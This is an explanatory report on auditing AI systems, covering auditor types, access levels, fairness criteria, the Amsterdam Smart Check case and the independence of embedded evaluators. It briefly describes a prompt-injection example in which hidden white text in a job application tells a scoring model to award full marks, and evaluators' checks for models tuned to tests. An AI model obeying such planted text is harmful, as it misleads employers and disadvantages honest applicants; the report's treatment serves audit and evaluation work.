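# Open-source and independent audits of AI systems: who can audit, what access they need, and whether audits lead to ethical compliance

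## What an AI audit is, and three meanings of "open-source audit"

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. Companies audit their own products, customers audit their suppliers, regulators audit the firms they oversee, and academics and journalists audit systems without being invited. The systems range from tools that score job applicants or criminal defendants to the general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

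AI auditing is young, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that it still lacks the settled tools, metrics and procedures of financial or healthcare auditing. People use the word "audit" for anything from a benchmark run to a legal inspection. The term "open-source audit" is even looser, since it can refer to the auditor's tools, the system under audit, or who may do the auditing.

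### The parts of an audit

We use one example throughout. A software firm, the developer, sells a model that scores job applications from 0 to 100. An employer, the deployer, buys the model and invites everyone who scores above 70 to an interview. An auditor checks whether the arrangement puts women at a disadvantage.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and using it to judge how far the audit criteria are met. Applying each part of this definition to the hiring case involves a choice.

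The auditor has to choose the object of the audit, which could be the model alone or the model together with the cut-off of 70 and the recruiter who reads the scores. The choice matters because a model that looks harmless can do harm if the cut-off is badly placed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

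The auditor next needs a criterion, a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. A common one in American employment practice is the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The evidence might be last year's records, showing that 500 men and 500 women applied and that the employer invited 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below 80%, so the auditor records a finding that the arrangement does not meet the criterion.

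The auditor then has to deliver the report. A board or regulator may receive the full text, while the public gets a summary. Brundage and colleagues want the report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. They also want it to state the conditions under which the conclusions hold, because a developer can change the model soon after the audit. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that an audit produces information but guarantees nothing. The ratio of 0.75, for example, helps applicants only if the employer moves the cut-off or a regulator or court intervenes.

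### Neighbouring activities

A test produces a measurement, which becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a criterion. For example, the firm's engineers might find that the model agrees with experienced recruiters on 85 applications out of 100, but that result alone doesn't establish whether 85 is enough. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise, not an audit.

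In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail. For example, a red team might hide white text in an application that a model will score, instructing the model to award full marks. One success proves that the weakness exists, but a week without success proves much less, because the team may not have thought of the attacks that would work. An auditor can use a red team's results as evidence, but red-teamers don't have to judge the system against a criterion or reach a verdict.

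Certification is a decision to vouch for something, usually by issuing a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard. The certifying body bases that decision on an audit. Many audits lead to no certificate, either because nobody asked for one or because the findings were bad.

A legal conformity assessment is a procedure that the law requires before a product can be sold. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues explain that such systems need a conformity assessment, a signed declaration and a CE label before they reach the market. In certain cases, including biometric systems, a "notified body", which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, makes the assessment. The Act lets developers of hiring tools do their own assessment, so the model in the example could carry a CE label without any outsider having looked at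 it.

American policy debates often use one phrase for several of these activities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. The broad term is convenient for surveying bills, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone has stated a criterion.

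### First-, second- and third-party audits

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certifier or government agency.

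In the hiring example, a first-party audit is done by the software firm's own audit department. This can still be a genuine audit. An older ISO wording, which ERA, the EU's railway agency, reproduces, requires only that the people doing the check are not responsible for the object they check, and an internal department can satisfy that if it did not build the model. Internal auditors also tend to see the most, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom see the results and tend not to trust them.

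If the employer examines the model before buying it, that is a second-party audit. The employer has good reason to be thorough, since a faulty tool could make it miss out on good staff and perhaps face a lawsuit. But its interests differ from the applicants', and an employer satisfied with the people it hires may never ask about those it rejected.

A third-party auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and the system's developer and users have no control over the auditor. An outside consultancy that follows the developer's instructions and reports only to them is doing an internal audit on their behalf. University researchers and journalists can also be third-party auditors, although ISO's examples do not include them and they often work without the consent of the company they examine.

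### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can find depends on what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software security testing and added two of their own. One is "outside-the-box" access. The other is "de facto white-box" access, a generous form of grey-box access in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. For the hiring model the four main kinds come to this:

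- **Black-box access**: the auditor can submit applications and read the scores, and no more. One obvious use is to submit two applications that differ only in the first name.
- **Grey-box access**: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probability behind each score, or some of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on the way from application to score.
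- **White-box access**: the auditor gets the whole model, including its architecture, all its activations and its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). The auditor can trace which parts of an application move the score, or train the model further to see what changes.
- **Outside-the-box access**: the auditor gets what surrounds the model. Here that means the past hiring decisions the firm trained it on, the code, the design documents, the logs, the firm's own test results, and engineers who will answer questions.

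An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse. Someone with the weights might discover that the model marks down applications that mention a women's sports team, but would need the training records to learn that it picked this up from ten years of one biased recruiter's choices. In practice, access tends to depend on the type of auditor. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes white-box access as typical for internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, and black-box for outside researchers and civil society.

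Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding embarrassment. The weights and training method are trade secrets, and a hiring tool's training records contain other people's CVs. Even black-box access carries some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier work in which outsiders used ordinary query access to extract training data or to train a cheaper imitation of the model.

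### Three meanings of "open-source audit"

One meaning of "open-source audit" concerns the method. The auditor uses tools that anyone can obtain and publishes the procedure so that others can repeat the audit or find mistakes in it. There are many audit tools, though not all are public. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a review by Ojewale and colleagues of 435 audit-related tools.

Another meaning of "open-source audit" is an audit of a system whose weights, code or training data are public, so that an auditor can examine them without asking. The European Open Source AI Index gives the example of LAION-5B, a collection of images for training image generators. Because it was public, outsiders could audit the training data behind a number of major image models. Public weights similarly let outsiders look for flaws in ways that a closed release does not allow, and the *Frontier Open-Weight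 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this scrutiny as a form of governance in its own right.

How much of a system is public affects what an auditor can test. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of models that approximate calculations for electricity grids, describes what its auditors needed. With only the source code and training recipe, they could have tested the untrained network. To test what it had learned, they also needed the trained weights and the exact steps that turn a raw case file into the model's input. Likewise, the hiring model's weights are of little use to someone who does not know how the firm converts a CV into numbers. Even if everything is published, training usually involves some randomness that nobody can replay exactly, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published data produced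 the published weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed specifically to make that check possible.

The remaining meaning concerns permission. Any outsider may carry out the audit, without the developer choosing the auditor or approving the questions.

People often conflate these meanings because in open-source software the code, the tools and the right to inspect usually come together. With AI systems, it is easy to have one without the others.

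An audit of the hiring model could be open only in its method. The firm keeps its weights and data secret and admits a single auditor under contract, who uses a public toolkit and publishes every step. The firm could also run the public tests itself. The power-grid study proposes that developers of closed models do this by applying published transformations to their inputs (for a hiring tool, reordering the sections of a CV, which should not change the score) and releasing signed or hashed records of the results. A signature lets readers detect later tampering with the record, but it does not show that the firm ran the tests honestly.

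Now suppose the firm publishes the weights, but under a licence that forbids anyone to test the model and publish the results without its consent. It gives that consent to one consultancy, which uses private software and doesn't disclose its procedure. The system is public, but the audit method is secret and other outsiders don't have permission to do their own audits. Even under a more permissive licence, outsiders might still be unable to examine the employer's installation, including its cut-off and applicant records.

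Finally, the firm might publish nothing about the model but offer anyone a test account and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who probe the model in good faith. A journalist could then test it with home-made scripts and publish the results without the scripts. Anyone may audit this system, although neither the system nor the journalist's method is open.

### Compliance with law and adherence to ethics

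ISO uses "compliance" and "non-compliance" when the audit criteria are legal requirements, and the general terms "conformity" and "nonconformity" for other criteria. Everyday talk of "ethical compliance" blurs this distinction, but legal compliance can differ from conformity with ethical criteria. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no ratio that a tool must reach. An employer can therefore comply by having the audit done and publishing a summary, even if the summary reports a ratio such as 0.75.

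Auditors can also legitimately use ethical criteria, and Diakopoulos lists ethical principles alongside standards and regulations as possible sources of an auditor's expectations. But evidence can't confirm or refute a principle such as "treat applicants fairly" until someone defines it more precisely. In the example of the 1,000 applications, suppose 200 of the men and 150 of the women met the job's stated requirements, and the model selected exactly those people. The model would fail the four-fifths rule, with the same ratio of 0.75 as before, but pass a rule that equally qualified men and women should have an equal chance of an interview. More data will not settle which rule is the right measure of fairness. Someone has to choose one and defend the choice against objections, such as that the stated requirements themselves favour men.

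This happened with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool called AVOIR could validate both claims, each under its own definition of fairness, so the two sides could disagree without either having miscalculated.

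An auditor can therefore establish that a system meets a specific criterion and say which principle the criterion is supposed to express. If the report only calls the system "ethical", readers can't see which criterion was used or dispute whether it fits the principle. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how an audit without clear standards gives false assurance and lets the company take credit for work it hasn't done.

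### The position in late 2026

These distinctions have become urgent because the leading developers have promised outside evaluators much deeper access than before, and nobody has settled the terms. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the companies' calls for embedded evaluators and demanded, among other things, that evaluators keep full editorial control. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,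 had also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The developers choose the few organisations that get this access. Most other third-party auditors are more independent of the companies, as Goyal and colleagues observe, but they see far less.

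## Turning an ethical principle into something an auditor can test

An auditor with as much access to a company as an employee still needs a criterion precise enough to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for auditing robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change. The auditor takes a specific claim about a specific system, attaches an acceptance criterion such as a minimum accuracy on blurred images, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Auditors can use the same steps for fairness, though people disagree far more about the criterion.

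### From principle to verdict

In the hiring example, selection rates of 30% and 40% gave an impact ratio of 0.75, so the arrangement failed the four-fifths rule. The test is narrower than the principle behind it, that the model should not put women at a disadvantage. The ratio doesn't show why the employer invites fewer women, or whether the women it turned away could have done the job.

The benchmark comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies "generally" regard a failure to meet it as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still try to show that its selection method is job-related.

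The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then dropped them from its own rules, although the law firm NT Lakis advised in August that they remained valid for private employers. By then the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had announced that it meant to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was under White House review by October. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned employers not to treat the Justice Department's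 opinion as permission to stop monitoring hiring tools. These changes do not affect the ratio of 0.75, but an auditor who compares it with 0.8 should now state whose benchmark that is and what legal force it had on the date of the report.

### How many cases a finding needs

An auditor who only wants to know what happened last year can find the answer in the records. Usually the auditor also wants to know how future applicants will fare under the same arrangement. For that purpose, last year's 500 men and 500 women are a sample, and chance alone could have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

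For two groups of n people each, with selection rates of 40% and 30%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / n].

With n = 500, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the underlying gap could plausibly be anything from 4 to 16 points. To get the margin down to 3 points, the auditor sets the expression equal to 0.03 and solves for n, which gives 0.45 × (1.96 / 0.03)², or about 1,920 cases per group. Halving the margin again would take four times as many.

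Testing against the four-fifths rule takes even more data. With 1,920 people in each group, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.69 to 0.82, so the auditor could be confident that a gap exists but not that the ratio is below 0.8. Showing that would take roughly 3,500 people per group if the observed ratio stayed at 0.75. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one kind of job, so their auditors must pool records from several employers, send in test applications, or report that the result is uncertain.

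### When criteria conflict

More data doesn't help when two reasonable criteria conflict, as they did for the model that selected exactly the qualified applicants. The conflict can be much greater than in that example. If 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women who apply are qualified, an error-free screen has an impact ratio of 20% / 50% = 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's benchmark of 0.8. The employer could reach 0.8 only by introducing errors, such as inviting 20 unqualified women or turning away 25 qualified men.

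Real screens do make errors, which creates another conflict, the kind at issue in the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose the screen invites 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group. Its error rates are the same for men and women, but it invites 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, against 16 qualified and 16 unqualified women. An invited man has an 80% chance of being qualified and an invited woman 50%, so a recruiter could reasonably complain that an invitation means different things for the two groups.

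An auditor can calculate how much each criterion would disadvantage each group. Choosing between them is an ethical decision, because it determines who bears the errors, and the auditor has no authority to make it alone. If fewer women are qualified because employers have kept them out of training, there is a case for equal invitation rates. For a job in which an unqualified person could kill someone, there is a stronger case for ensuring that invited candidates are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. Someone also has to define "qualified" before the auditor can count the qualified candidates in each group.

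### What a clean result proves

Some criteria allow no violations. An auditor might require that changing the first name on an application never moves its score across a cut-off of 70. The auditor draws 1,000 past applications at random, changes the first names and finds no violation.

An auditor who finds no violations in 1,000 independent tests can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model that scores a million applications a year could therefore still commit up to about 3,000 violations a year. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a violation.

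The bound holds only for inputs like those the auditor tested. If the 1,000 tests were really ten CVs with a hundred pairs of names each, they were not independent and prove much less. If every CV was in English, the result doesn't show how the system treats CVs in Spanish. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise argue that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, and that it can go out of date when the model or the incoming data change. The bound also doesn't limit how often someone deliberately looking for failures will find them, since that person won't pick applications at random.

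### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to pick out those that deserved investigation. The city chose a criterion, tested the model against it, corrected the model and tested again, but the result still did not hold up. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for the method and figures, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the story from the same journalistic investigation.

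Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements and visit the homes of people who apply for benefits. By the city's figures, more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them. Its data scientists trained a model called Smart Check on 3,400 past cases, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow.

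The project also had institutional safeguards. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch government register, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and describes training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

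For its fairness criterion the city chose the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
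| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of people who did not need investigating did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the people it flagged did not need investigating? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, which is worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants, and this difference makes the measures likely to conflict. The labels are also open to question, because they came from earlier human judgements and the city admitted that the labelling was subjective.

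The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and it did the reverse among those who had not. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal. The project manager, Paul de Koning, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

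In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

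Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why its bias shifted to different groups. The reversal may be partly due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3.1. Higher error rates would make the finding firmer.

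The choice of groups mattered as well as the choice of metric. Lighthouse Reports tested whether the model treated parents differently, which the city had never done, and found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that reweighting had widened the gap. When the groups' underlying rates differ, an imperfect model can't close every gap at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several together. The newsroom therefore goes too far when it argues that reducing one bias always increases another.

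After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that this was "a bit like no decision". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the city should never have scored applicants. An audit of the model's error rates could not settle that disagreement. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes, not just adjusting the algorithm afterwards.

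### Auditing the organisation, the model and the application

Smart Check had one purpose and one user, but a general-purpose language model may be used in thousands of products, which makes it harder to say what an audit should examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit examines the model after its initial training and before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it.

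Suppose the hiring firm had built its tool on another company's language model. A governance audit would examine who at that company can block a release and what happens when a test goes badly. A model audit could check whether the model describes identical careers differently under men's and women's names. Only an application audit would examine the cut-off of 70 and the actual invitations. Mökander and colleagues want the results from each layer to inform the audits of the others. If a model audit found a bias against women's names, for example, the application's auditor would know to look for it. They leave open who should do the audits and who should act on them.

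Good management does not guarantee a good AI system. Amsterdam followed an unusually careful process, and its model still failed. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method for examining both the process and its outcomes. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, but say they have not shown that better processes cause better outcomes.

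### Criteria for general-purpose models

Auditors of general-purpose models can take their criteria from the law, management standards, or the developer's own promises. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. An auditor can check whether an evaluation took place, but the law sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

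ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. An auditor can check each of these using documents and interviews. Because the standard applies to the management system, a company can meet it without its model reaching any particular level of safety or fairness. Kim and colleagues note that organisations mainly use such guidance internally.

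Developers' promises are often closer to the risks that worry people. According to *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy as dangers to track. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. This is worth doing, particularly where no law covers the risk, and a broken promise is an important finding.

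A company that writes its own audit criteria can choose easy ones. If it drops a danger from its framework, an auditor working from the new version has no criterion to test it against. Two developers can both meet their own criteria while one tolerates far more risk than the other, so readers can't compare their audit results. The people who bear the risk have had no part in deciding how much is acceptable.

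The German Marshall Fund describes settlements in which the US Federal Trade Commission required companies to obtain outside privacy assessments, but the assessors measured each firm against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

### Audit-washing and the case for a standards board

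Critics call such false assurance "audit-washing", after greenwashing. The objection can apply even when the auditors are independent and blunt. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report, in July 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company's chief operating officer replied that it would adopt more of their proposals, but not all. According to the German Marshall Fund, the auditors had no predetermined standard to work from and no way to enforce change, so it was unclear what failing the audit meant.

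The audit made damaging findings public, which a pure publicity exercise would not have done. Smart Check is also a mixed case. Before the pilot, the city cited its bias analysis in the public register as evidence that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did. Without the pilot, that analysis would have given false assurance, although nobody had set out to mislead. The city avoided this because it tested the model again on live cases and was willing to stop.

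Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI audit standards board to set and revise the rules for audits. They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", that standards written by the industry lack credibility, and that regulation tends to be static. They would model the board on the independent bodies that maintain standards in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. It would promote audits of both finished AI systems and how companies develop them, since some problems, such as tampered training data, may be undetectable in the final model. It would also look at safety culture, for example whether employees think safety matters at their company.

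They oppose fixing detailed standards now because AI systems change too quickly. A standard suited to ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. New abilities can appear in larger models without warning. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when other people build new tools around it. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT turned models that only produced text into agents that could pursue multi-step plans, a use that no earlier internal audit had tested for. Fixed tests can also leak. OpenAI, for example, had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI.

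While a board waits to set criteria, companies can keep choosing convenient ones. But some criteria go out of date faster than others. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may need revision every few months. The four-fifths rule has been usable since 1978, because an auditor can count invitations in the same way whether the employer used a paper test or a neural network. A board could therefore settle early how auditors should measure outcomes and report uncertainty, and keep revising its tests of what models can do.

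An audit standards board would still have to choose between incompatible ideas of fairness, and technical expertise gives it no special authority to choose. Manheim and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to stay involved. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council and then went ahead despite the council's objections, so a board's rules would need to specify what happens when affected people object.

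## Who can audit: independence, competence and pay

An auditor applies criteria that someone else has set. For the hiring model, the auditor could be anyone from the software firm's own audit department to a rejected applicant who compares notes with friends. These auditors differ in what they can see, who pays them, and what happens to them if they report something the company dislikes.

### The candidates

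Developers still do much of the testing themselves. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues note that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

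Specialist nonprofits and government institutes do much of the outside testing of the most advanced models. METR focuses on what AI agents can do on their own. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster and whether the models' safeguards would prevent this. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, studies how models behave. Nine countries and the European Union work together on methods for measuring advanced AI, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

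| Auditor | Usual access | Who pays | What it may publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Whatever management grants, up to everything | The developer or deployer | What management approves | Their careers depend on the company they judge |
| Accounting and certification firms | Documents, controls and staff, sometimes system tests | Usually the audited company | Often a certificate or summary, while the client gets the full report | They want to keep the client and may lack AI expertise |
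| Specialist nonprofits (METR, SecureBio, Transluce) | Public models, and unreleased ones by agreement | Donors, and in some cases developers | Their own reports, often after the developer has checked for secrets | The developer can refuse access next time |
| Government institutes | Unreleased models, by agreement or under a legal power | Taxpayers | Methods and some results | A new government can change their remit |
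| Academics | Public interfaces and open-weight models | Universities and grant-makers | Whatever contracts and terms of use allow | Papers may appear after the model has been replaced |
| Journalists and civil society | Public interfaces, official records, leaks and affected people | Readers and donors | Whatever they can defend legally | They seldom see inside the system |
| Ordinary users | The product itself | Nobody | Complaints and posts | They can't see how the system treats other people |

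Ordinary users have the least access, but they encounter the system under real conditions and may notice a problem first. A woman whom the hiring model rejects can't know what score a man with the same CV would have received. If several hundred applicants pooled their results, a researcher could start to build a sample, though it would probably be skewed towards people with a grievance.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, accepts that outsiders can confirm a safety claim, bring an independent method or supply expertise that a company lacks. It recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Security justifies some of this caution, because each outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed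 its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably ask how secure an evaluator's systems are before sharing an unreleased model.

### What independence consists of

It is safer to treat independence as several conditions than as a single property, because an auditor can meet some of them and fail others.

One condition for an auditor's independence is that the audited company neither owns nor governs it. A company that owns its auditor or has seats on the auditor's board can replace managers who approve unfavorable reports.

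The auditor should also have no other significant business with the company. If an auditor charges $50,000 for the audit but earns $2 million a year from the same client for consulting, an unwelcome finding could lose it forty times the audit fee. Enron's financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, had this conflict in 2000, when Enron paid it more for other services than for auditing its books. American law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

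An auditor's pay should not depend on the findings, as it would with a bonus for a clean report. A fixed fee avoids this, but if the client can choose another auditor next year, the current auditor still has a financial reason to please the client.

Editorial control means that the auditor chooses the methods and decides what the report concludes. Without it, the client can rewrite the summary even if an honest auditor has done good work. Finally, the auditor needs protection from retaliation, because a company could sue, stop paying or cut off access. Losing access may be the worst of these for a body that exists to test unreleased models.

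The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 lists minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Its signatories want companies to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want limits on retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report.

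The other three conditions in the letter concern what evaluators can do with their independence:

- **Several evaluators.** Each company should take in more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements. It then can't rely on a single sympathetic evaluator.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and contract terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may ask for redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
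- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to staff one-to-one.

Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies adopted their proposal. Its conditions therefore deserve close examination, but most of them are familiar from other kinds of auditing.

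The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as one attempt to write such terms down. SecureBio, which helped develop it, explains in its principles for model assessment how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters to see what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. If SecureBio considers its access inadequate, it says so in the public report. It chooses its own methods and controls the write-up. Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result just because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

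SecureBio has added its own rules to guard against developers tuning a model to the test. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the others. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have been trained on them. SecureBio also reports results to developers as summary statistics, so that they can't work on particular questions.

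The letter links to work by three early adopters of AEF-1, the evaluators Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Adopting AEF-1 limits the terms they will accept, but it doesn't oblige any developer to offer those terms, and a developer that dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator. AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, is also less strict than the letter about other business dealings. It calls for disclosure of these dealings, while the letter rules out significant ones. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives.

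### Anthropic and Accenture

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity.

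The arrangement fails the letter's condition on other business. The two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its family of models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the models that its evaluators will judge. A finding that kept a new Claude model off the market could cost both companies sales.

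Accenture uses the models itself, so it doesn't count as a third-party auditor. It is more like the employer who examines the hiring model before buying it.

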